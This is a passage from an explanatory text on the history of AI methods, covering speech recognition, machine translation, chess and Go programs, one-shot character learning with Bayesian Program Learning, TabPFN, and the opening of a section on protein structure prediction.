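Grammatical knowledge helped less than the group had hoped, and adding parts of speech to the language model brought no improvement. Ney (2009), in *Statistical Methods*, lists among the lessons of 30 years of speech recognition that phonetics and linguistics contributed little. IBM's system still contained much explicit structure. A dictionary spelled each word as a series of phones, the basic sounds of a language, and the group later gave each phone a separate model for every pair of neighbours. With about 50 phones, this would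 require 125,000 models, so a program grouped similar contexts so that they could share a model.

### Neural networks take over by stages

By around 2010, most recognisers scored the audio with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves describing the sounds typical of each HMM state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains the first neural replacement, a network that takes several consecutive slices of audio and gives the probability of each HMM state. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state, so the recogniser divides the network's output by how common the state is. If the network gives 0.3 to a state that makes up 1 percent of speech and 0.4 to one that makes up 4 percent, the scores are 30 and 10, so the rarer state fits the audio better.

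*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) tested a deep neural network on recorded telephone conversations, after training it on more than 300 hours of speech from the Switchboard collection. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken, fell from 27.4 percent with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5 percent with the network. A shorter paper with the same title (Yu, Seide and Li) reports that the network matched an older type of system trained on about six times as much speech. By 2013 the relative reduction in errors had passed 40 percent, and *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) called it arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the field's history.

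Seide was describing his own team's work, but the 2011 result is unusually good evidence about which part mattered. The system kept the HMM and its context-dependent states, so the gain came from the acoustic scores. Because it was still a hybrid, the result gave no reason to think that a network could recognize speech without the HMM.

Over the next decade, researchers removed the HMM too. In an end-to-end recogniser, an encoder network turns the audio into vectors, and a decoder network writes the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text so far. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct transcript more probable. The system estimates P(W | A) directly and needs no phones or pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained this way on 680,000 hours of recordings, roughly 2,000 times as much as Seide and colleagues used. Because Whisper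 had so much more data, its accuracy is not a measure of how much the field gained by dropping the HMM.

Translation followed the same path. Jelinek's group began work on it in 1987 with the formula Ê = argmax P(F | E) P(E), which treats a French sentence F as a garbled version of an English original E. The system estimated how words correspond from the records of the Canadian parliament, which are kept in both languages. In 1988 a conference reviewer rejected the first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science." *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), an introduction to a talk by Peter Brown and Robert Mercer of the IBM group, credits their work with launching the field that led to Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. Later statistical systems translated phrases instead of single words, and in 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system with an end-to-end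 neural network. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues had bilingual people rate translations from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the average was 3.69 for the phrase-based system, 4.26 for the network and 4.64 for human translators, so the network closed 60 percent of the gap. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences, so the ratings do not show how well the network would translate a contract or a novel.

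### Accents, noise and rare languages

Speech recognition is now very accurate for clear English. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 60 systems and found that the most accurate in English joined a speech encoder to an LLM that writes the text. One of them, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen-2.5B, had a word error rate of 1.6 percent on clean audiobook recordings, but about 10 percent on meetings and on company earnings calls with a wide range of accents.

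Speech recognition is harder in languages with few recordings, because a network has less to learn from. In late 2025 Meta reported that its Omnilingual ASR system covered more than 1,600 languages and got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of them. In the remaining languages, roughly 350, it got 10 percent or more wrong.

In translation, general-purpose LLMs now compete with systems built for the task. The 2025 shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's main annual comparison, covered 60 systems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or near the top in most language pairs that people rated. The organisers chose difficult texts and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Automatic translation and dictation are now everyday services, but neither has changed society on the scale that Karnofsky's definition requires.

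### What outlived the probabilistic models

The most important idea still in use is the language model. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 claim that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion. LLMs are first trained to predict the next piece of text, which amounts to estimating that probability. The term "language model" comes from Jelinek's group, as does "perplexity", a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 7 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. Developers still use perplexity to evaluate LLMs.

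IBM's approach to data also lasted. When the group wanted English sentences with their grammar marked, it valued quantity over quality and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators, expecting their mistakes to cancel out. Jelinek also persuaded DARPA to support a shared collection of language data, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium. Common data and error measures let research groups check each other's claims, which Cyc's critics could never do with Cyc's.

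The leading systems have largely dropped the explicit model of how words give rise to sound. That model let IBM improve P(W) with ordinary text that nobody had read aloud, whereas an end-to-end recogniser trained from scratch needs recordings paired with transcripts. Recent systems that use an LLM as the decoder recover this advantage, because the LLM has already learned from huge amounts of text. However, they do not multiply two separate models together, so an engineer can no longer use the two factors to tell whether a mistake came from the sound or from the expected wording.

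Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later cited speech recognition as evidence that general methods that exploit computation beat hand-written knowledge. The record supports him on hand-written grammar and pronunciation rules. It is less clear that explicit probabilistic structure held the field back, since HMMs let researchers learn from a few hundred hours of speech when nobody had hundreds of thousands.

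## Chess and Go

Chess and Go are good tests of AI methods because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and programs can play each other thousands of times. The strongest programs in both games search through possible moves, which is a symbolic method. They also need a way to judge positions, which experts used to write by hand and neural networks now learn.

### Alpha-beta search and Deep Blue

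A chess program chooses its moves by a procedure called minimax search. It looks some number of moves ahead, because it cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, and gives each position it reaches a score. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides play their best, with White choosing the move that leads to the highest score and Black the move that leads to the lowest.

Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +3 and +5 for White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth −1. B is therefore worth at most −1, which is worse for White than A, so the program can skip evaluating the second reply.

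This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White is already sure of (here 3), and beta is the score Black can hold White to in the line being examined (here −1). The program abandons a line once alpha is at least as high as beta, and this never changes the final choice. The order in which the program examines moves matters, because if it had begun with B, it would have had to score all four positions. With a good order, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

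IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, ran this kind of search on 480 custom chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the machine's average speed in the match as 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), and it followed checks and forced replies much further.

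Deep Blue scored a position by adding up the values of the patterns in it. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a particular piece on a particular square. For a rook, the chips checked whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file and whether the rook could safely reach the far end of the board. The team set and tuned these values with the help of grandmasters and software tools.

An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996. Campbell and his colleagues decided the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation, partly to fix weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. But they also more than doubled the number of chips, so the two matches do not show how much of the improvement came from better chess knowledge.

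### Why Go was harder

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, while a Go position often has more than 200. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore means considering about 800,000 sequences of moves in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

The bigger problem was evaluating positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves much later in the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge they needed.

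Monte Carlo tree search partly avoided the problem. Early versions played many quick games from a position to the end and counted the wins, instead of scoring the position directly. Programs that used hand-written patterns to guide these games reached strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions, which learned from human games and from self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4 games to 1.

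### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, used no human games and no quick playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs. One is a probability for each move, and the other is a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses both outputs to build a tree, one simulation at a time:

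1. From the current position, the program keeps choosing the most promising move until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates that position and gives a probability for each move from it.
3. The program updates the average value and the visit count of every move on the path.

In the first step, "most promising" means the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

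Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives that move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it. The sum runs over all moves b from the position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is larger for moves the network rates as more probable, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, c is 1, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. After 64 simulations, A has 49 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has 15 visits and an average value of 0.3. A's total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 8/50, or about 0.23, and B's is 0.3 + 0.2 × 8/16 = 0.4. The next simulation goes to B because its total is higher, even though the network gave A four times the probability.

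AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and then chose a move according to the visit counts. If B ended up with 1,200 of the visits, its share π(B) would be 0.75. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The network's probability for B would thus move from 0.2 towards 0.75, and the next search would start from better suggestions. The rules of Go decide who won each finished game, so the program is not merely learning to agree with itself.

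After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it as a player within the first day of self-play training. AlphaGo Zero was slow, however, to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

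AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero was still the stronger player in DeepMind's tests.

### Taking the search away

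Silver and colleagues tested the final AlphaGo Zero network without search by having it play whichever move it gave the highest probability. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of the time. The network alone reached 3,055, and the full program reached 5,185. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

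Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the first published AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors. Two improvements to the network's design added about 600 points each, so search was not the only source of progress. The network had learned from millions of searches, so removing search after training does not show what a network could have learned without it.

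*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes similar comparisons in chess, which include Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Network chooses a move directly | Network evaluates the position after each legal move | Network with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
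| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales. In chess, search added 440 to 480 points to the better of the two network-only players.

Ruoss and colleagues then trained a new network to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. A transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, learned to predict these estimates. During a game, it scored every legal move and the program played the one with the highest score.

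This player reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only about 1 percent of their starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorised positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, also reports a network that can find the only drawing move in a difficult position without search.

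Against other programs, however, Ruoss and colleagues' player was rated only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and may punish tactical mistakes more reliably. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because several moves could all look like certain wins and, with no memory of its earlier moves, it might switch between plans. The team let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the player still used some search.

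The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search program finds. But the network's training examples had to be produced by search first, which took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing.

### Stockfish adopts a network

Until 2020, Stockfish used alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation, as Deep Blue had. That August, its developers added a small neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). The network's inputs describe which pieces stand on which squares. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can update the first layer's sums without recalculating them all.

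The search stayed the same, so tests between the two versions isolated the effect of the evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and 89.5 points over 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* notes that the new version examined only half as many positions a second. Its better evaluation of each position more than made up for the lost speed.

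Stockfish's old evaluation fell further behind as the neural networks improved. According to the project's wiki, quoted in the Lichess forum thread *sf wiki exploration*, it was about 250 points behind, and the developers deleted it in August 2023. Stockfish's developers say the networks for Stockfish 18, released in 2026, learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Stockfish, the leading search program, now gets its chess knowledge largely from Leela, which taught itself to play.

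*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a standard computer chess list rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on 19 April 2026. The gap depends on the hardware and time limits, but both programs are far stronger than any human. Both combine explicit search with a learned evaluation. This fits Sutton's argument that general methods, including both search and learning, outperform hand-written knowledge.

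### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose LLMs play chess by writing their moves as text, and in 2025 many could not reliably finish a game. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but those without special training in reasoning won only 0.7 percent of games on average and lost 72 percent because they kept giving invalid moves or instructions. Reasoning models won 45 percent and lost 24 percent for the same reason. OpenAI's o3, one of the best, had a rating of about 758 against a chess engine.

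Rates of illegal moves depend heavily on the test. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small model trained for chess made illegal moves 30.7 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent when the prompt listed the legal moves. In one version of the test, o3 gave 51 percent of its answers in the wrong format but made illegal moves only 1.6 percent of the time. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) instead counts unreadable answers as illegal moves, which made up 14.4 percent of the answers from Claude Opus but only 0.07 percent from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

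The newest models play much better. In November 2026, the independent leaderboard chessbenchllm (*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among LLMs with a rating of 2,243, about the level of a strong club player. That rating is based on only 13 games, and the plausible range is 2,038 to 2,449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated 1,996 after 61 games, and 99.5 percent of its moves were legal on the first attempt. If errors are independent, it would still attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 percent of games in which it makes 40 moves. Stockfish never attempts an illegal move, because it chooses from a list of legal moves that its code generates from the rules.

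Progress has also been uneven, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it plays chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model with no reasoning training, is rated 1,643 on the same leaderboard, while the much newer GPT-5.5 is rated 378 at its high reasoning setting, slightly below the program that moves at random. Ruoss and colleagues had also found the older model surprisingly good, with a rating of 1,755. That model may have learned from many written game records.

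### What the rules provide

AlphaGo Zero started without human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules of Go. According to Silver and colleagues, these included the legal moves in each position, the position that follows each move, and the score at the end. The program could therefore easily test millions of plans and determine with certainty which side had won. Chess and Go show how much search and learning can improve each other under these conditions.

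Most economic work does not offer the exact simulation, repeated trials and full information available in chess and Go. A company considering a price rise cannot calculate next month's sales as exactly as a chess program calculates the next position. It also cannot try the rise 29 million times, the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's longer training run, or see its competitors' plans. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives such hidden information as a reason for Google DeepMind to add poker and the deception game Werewolf to its chess tests of LLMs.

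A program can learn a simulator instead of being given one. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict those consequences of a move that mattered for its search, though it still practised on games with exact rules and scores. A program planning for a business would have to learn its simulator from limited and changing data. Its search for the best plan may then find one that looks good only because the simulator is wrong.

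Some valuable work has exact rules. A proof checker can test every step of a mathematical proof, so DeepMind's AlphaProof could apply AlphaZero's method to mathematics.

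## Learning a concept from a few examples

AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn Go, but a person who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting, copy it and guess how the writer moved the pen. Probabilistic AI has had its best results in learning from so few examples, because an explicit model of how examples are produced already contains much of what a program would otherwise have to learn from data.

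The standard test of learning from a few examples is Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 real and invented alphabets. It contains 20 drawings of each character, with a recording of the pen's path for each drawing. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to test Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a system that learns a character by working out how someone might have drawn it.

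### A letter as a program

BPL treats each character as a short program for moving a pen. To invent a character, it makes a series of random choices:

1. It picks the number of strokes. A stroke lasts from pressing the pen down to lifting it.
2. It assembles each stroke from a library of about 1,250 simple movements. Each choice depends on the movement before it, so the model can capture common patterns such as right angles.
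3. It decides where each new stroke begins. The probability is 0.5 for a point along an earlier stroke, 0.11 for the end of one, 0.05 for the start of one, and 0.34 for a position unrelated to the earlier strokes.

These choices define the character in general. To draw one example of it, BPL repeats the same movements with small random changes in shape, size and position, and then simulates ink on a grid of pixels. If ψ is the character, θ one drawing of it and I the image, then

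P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ)

The three factors are the probability of such a character, of this way of drawing it, and of these pixels given the drawing.

The capital letter T shows how the model chooses between explanations. The upright may be attached to the bar, or it may be an unrelated stroke that happens to start there. If an unrelated stroke had a 2 percent chance of starting on the bar, the second explanation would have a probability of 0.34 × 0.02 = 0.0068, against 0.5 for the first. Attachment would therefore be about 74 times as probable. Treating the upright as attached helps the model recognise other Ts, because an attached upright stays on the bar when the handwriting changes.

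To learn a new character, BPL infers the pen movements that produced a single image. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and finds their ends and forks. It then simulates a pen that traces the lines at random until it has covered them all. Straighter paths are more likely, and BPL treats lifting the pen as a 45-degree turn and retracing a line as a 90-degree turn. It generates up to 150 of these tracings, keeps the five most plausible and adjusts them to fit the original pixels. To judge whether another image shows the same character, BPL refits the five resulting programs to that image, allowing for ordinary variation in handwriting, and calculates how probable the image is under them.

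BPL's designers supplied the idea of a stroke, the four ways of placing one, the model of ink and the search method. BPL learned the library of movements, the probabilities and the normal amount of variation from pen recordings of 30 alphabets, none of which appeared in the test.

### BPL, people and neural networks

In the main test, the solver sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. The table includes two later networks. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum retrained a prototypical network, which places images of the same character close together in a space of vectors (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). Polis and Ilin built AttentiveMatcher, which compares two images part by part using a transformer's attention layers (*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*,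 2021).

| Solver | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| People (no Omniglot training) | 4.5% | not applicable |
| Siamese network, with distorted copies of the images | 8.0% | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |
| AttentiveMatcher | 2.5% | 21% |
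| AttentiveMatcher, with rotated characters added | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The 40 participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so BPL's lead over them is not firm evidence that it recognises characters better than people do. Its lead over the networks of 2015 is clearer, especially when training used only five alphabets. Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL. Errors rose to 14 percent when the model had to draw each character as a single curve, and to 11 percent when it allowed three times the normal variation between drawings. BPL's accuracy therefore depended on both the structure that people wrote and the statistics that it learned.

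Six years later, AttentiveMatcher overtook BPL on the full training set, but without rotated characters it made about five times as many errors as BPL on the small training set. Polis and Ilin also reported a perfect score, but they used the fact that the 20 test images all showed different characters. People and BPL did not have that information.

Polis and Ilin (last row of the table) rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters, which made the training set four times as large. That nearly closed the gap with BPL on five alphabets. Lake and colleagues object to this technique because most people learn only one or a few alphabets. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain human learning, but an engineer can rotate images with almost no effort, while writing a model of how people draw takes considerable expertise.

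Many of the impressive network results before 2019 came from an easier test in which the candidates belonged to different alphabets. The prototypical network had an error rate of only 4 percent on that version, also with the help of rotated characters.

### Drawing as well as recognising

Omniglot has five tasks: recognizing characters, working out the strokes in an image, drawing new examples of a character, inventing characters that fit an alphabet, and inventing characters freely. When judges compared sets of new examples drawn by people and by BPL, they identified the machine's set only 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. This rose to 59 percent when they could watch the drawings being made.

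By 2019, no other system had attempted all five tasks. The strongest successor, a hybrid system presented in Feinman and Lake's *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020), kept much of BPL's design. Feinman and Lake pointed out that BPL treats strokes as largely independent, so the characters it generates can look too simple. In their system, neural networks choose each stroke based on the drawing so far, while an explicit program controls the sequence and renders the ink. It handled four of the tasks with one model, but its recognition error was 5.7 percent, worse than BPL's.

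Networks with no model of pen strokes have since become good at drawing. In *Latent Representation Matters*, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, to produce variations on a single sketch. They compared the models' drawings with people's on how recognisable and original they were, and judged the gap "almost closed". Their main training set had 275,000 sketches, 500 in each of 550 categories. The models needed only one example of a new category, but only after much more training than BPL had.

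### Why exact inference becomes expensive

BPL uses only five explanations of an image because there are too many to compute them all. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values. Thirty variables give about a billion combinations, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Some models, such as the hidden Markov models used in speech recognition, have a structure that allows a shortcut, but no efficient shortcut is known for every model.

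Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in general Bayesian networks, which represent variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them, is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as the problems SAT solvers face, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If a logical formula has three variables, each set to true or false by a coin toss, and five of the eight combinations satisfy it, the formula comes out true with probability 5/8. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly could also quickly determine whether a formula has any solution, by checking whether the probability is above zero. The exact probability would also give the number of solutions.

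Practical systems therefore approximate. Sampling methods explore the hypotheses at random and spend more time on the probable ones. A common method proposes a small change to the current hypothesis and always accepts it if the new hypothesis is more probable. If the new hypothesis is only a quarter as probable, the method accepts the change a quarter of the time. This rule needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the program never computes the enormous sum in Bayes' rule. But the sampler can spend a long time near one good hypothesis and miss a better one elsewhere. Lake and colleagues had this problem when they tried a general sampling method on characters, so they wrote the specialised search.

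Variational methods take a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjust the parameters to match the true posterior as closely as possible. This is often faster, but a single bell curve cannot represent two very different explanations that are both plausible.

Current hardware adds to the disadvantage. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, found that multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, used 96.8 percent of a graphics processor's computing capacity, while two typical probabilistic calculations used 31 and 35 percent. They designed a chip that ran mixed neural and symbolic workloads 12 to 50 times faster than existing processors. That would be valuable in practice, but it would not remove the underlying difficulty, because a program that checks every combination could handle only five more yes-or-no variables in the same time if it ran 50 times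 faster.

### Training a network to imitate Bayes' rule

Another way to reduce the computation needed for each prediction is to do most of the work in advance. A prior-fitted network learns to make Bayesian predictions by training on a huge number of artificial datasets. The best known is TabPFN, which uses tables of data to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will return to hospital or a borrower will repay a loan.

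The network's developers write a generator that produces random tables, each with its own hidden rule connecting the columns to the answer. The generator acts as the prior, since it produces some kinds of rule more often than others. In training, the network receives a table with the answers filled in, plus a new row without its answer, and gradient descent improves its prediction for that row. When a user supplies a real table, the network takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights.

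As with a network trained on number games drawn from a prior, the loss function pushes the predictions towards the Bayesian answer. Consider all the artificial datasets that look exactly like the user's table, and suppose the hidden answer is "yes" in a share p of them. If the network gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when the answer q equals the share p. If p is 0.75, the loss is 0.56 for an answer of 0.75, but 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.65 for 0.9. The share p is also the Bayesian prediction, because the generator uses each rule as often as the prior specifies, and a rule appears among the matching tables in proportion to how often it produces such a table. Bayes' rule multiplies these two frequencies. The network never sees every possible table, so it only approximates the Bayesian prediction, which can be no better than the generator's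 assumptions.

### TabPFN against boosted trees

Boosted decision trees were the default method for data in tables for many years, and deep learning had trouble beating them. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost build hundreds of small trees of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the newest version of TabPFN, released in September. The first version accepted tables with up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while this one accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, it beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, in 91 percent of comparisons. On TabArena, which *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes as 51 datasets selected from 1,053, the TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first of 89 methods. The standard model also led AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many methods, by 130 Elo points,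 which corresponds to winning about 68 percent of comparisons. It used a fifth of the time AutoGluon did.

These are the company's own results, and a win rate measures how often a method is better but not by how much. On one dataset in *Beyond IID* (2026), an older version of TabPFN had an error of 0.228, compared with 0.231 for tuned CatBoost, and the uncertainty in each figure was about ten times the difference.

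Real data also vary across time and place. A hospital may use a model on patients from a new region, or a bank may use one trained on last year's customers. *Beyond IID* introduced a benchmark, BeyondArena, with many such cases, and TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall. But carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better on data from later periods or unfamiliar groups, and on very large tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models of this type, including TabPFN-3, on three real datasets, and all nine did worse when the population changed. The network learns its prior from artificial tables, so the prior cannot reflect how next year's borrowers will differ from this year's unless the generator includes such changes.

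TabPFN's success supports both deep learning and probabilistic AI. A neural network makes the predictions, and nobody can read off which rule it inferred from the data. However, its skill comes from a prior that people wrote as a program. An ordinary network trained only on the user's table would lack the knowledge in that prior.

The same idea works for language. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), generated many artificial languages from a Bayesian prior that favours simple patterns. They then trained a network's starting weights so that it could learn a new language of this kind from a few examples. The network learned such patterns about as well as a Bayesian program and needed far less computation for each language. It could also train on millions of words of English, which would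 have been impractical for the Bayesian program, but there its advantage over a network with ordinary starting weights was small, probably because the starting point matters less with so much text.

### Keeping the explicit model

Other researchers want a program to keep its model explicit, so that people can inspect it and the program can revise it directly. The company VERSES built AXIOM, which learns simple video games this way. It divides each image into objects, maintains probabilistic models of how they move and affect each other, and uses these models to plan. It updates the models after every frame without gradient descent, and adds components when they don't fit new data. In a 2025 paper, the company reported that AXIOM learned various games within 10,000 steps and generally did better than DreamerV3, a leading deep learning system. But the company created the ten games itself, and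 their plain, single-coloured objects suit a program that assumes the world consists of distinct objects. Independent tests on games that other people chose would be much stronger evidence.

BPL's main practical weakness is that experts spent a long time writing a program that works only on handwriting. *From Word Models to World Models* (Lionel Wong, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general approach, in which an LLM translates ordinary language into a probabilistic program and a separate inference engine runs it.

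Suppose a user describes a tug-of-war tournament. The LLM writes a program in which every player has an unknown strength, may be lazy in a particular match, and wins by pulling harder. If the user then reports that Ann beat Ben, the LLM adds this as a condition, and the inference engine raises its estimate of Ann's strength. If the user adds that Ben was lazy that day, the engine lowers the estimate, because his laziness explains part of the result. The LLM supplies general knowledge, and Bayes' rule keeps the conclusions consistent with each other.

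Wong and colleagues tested a later version in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), using stories about sports in which new details could introduce unanticipated variables. The hybrid's answers were closer to people's judgements than those of the same LLM alone, even when the LLM reasoned step by step. This is good evidence that the explicit program adds something, but agreement with people is not the same as accuracy, and sports stories are a narrow domain. Inference also still requires a lot of computation, and if the LLM leaves an important cause out of the program, the answers can be wrong even when the inference is carried out correctly.

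### Whether the advantage has survived

BPL is more data-efficient when all systems start with the same small amount of experience, such as five alphabets. But an LLM has already learned from an enormous amount of text and often images, so the useful comparison for a practical task is how much new data each system needs.

Large-scale pretraining does not always reduce the need for examples to a human level. *KamonBench* (2026) tested people and LLMs on Japanese family crests, which combine motifs according to a system of rules. After seeing a few examples, 44 percent of the participants did at least as well as the best LLM, and the rest did worse. In another test, with artificial crests, Claude described none correctly and GPT only one, while two much smaller networks trained on such crests made one error between them. In *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), which tests the perception of handwriting,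 people scored about 85 to 94 percent on the clearer styles and multimodal LLMs did poorly on all of them. These LLMs seem not to have fully acquired knowledge of how a hand moves, which is built into BPL. Neither benchmark included a probabilistic program, so the results show a weakness in LLMs but not that an explicit model would do better.

The case for probabilistic AI is weaker than it looked in 2015, because its advantage came mostly from prior knowledge, and there are now several ways to give a network such knowledge. AttentiveMatcher got it from rotated characters, and TabPFN got it from artificial tables. These methods work when people can easily generate realistic practice data. But anyone who can write a good generator already has something close to an explicit probabilistic model, and can either run inference on it directly or train a network to imitate the result. Direct inference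 makes more sense when the model changes often or people need to see its assumptions, as in a study of a rare disease with 20 patients. A network is usually better when the same kind of problem comes up thousands of times, because it can be trained once and reused.

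## Protein structures and weather forecasts

Proteins and the atmosphere both obey known physical laws, so scientists can write explicit models of them and calculate what will happen. Neural networks trained on past data now outperform those models at predicting protein structures and, on most measures, at forecasting the weather several days ahead. Both cases matter for Karnofsky's definition because the competing methods did work that scientists and governments already needed.

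### The search for a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into part of it. Finding one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, out of billions of known sequences.

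One approach is to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. The program must also calculate the forces very accurately, because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one.

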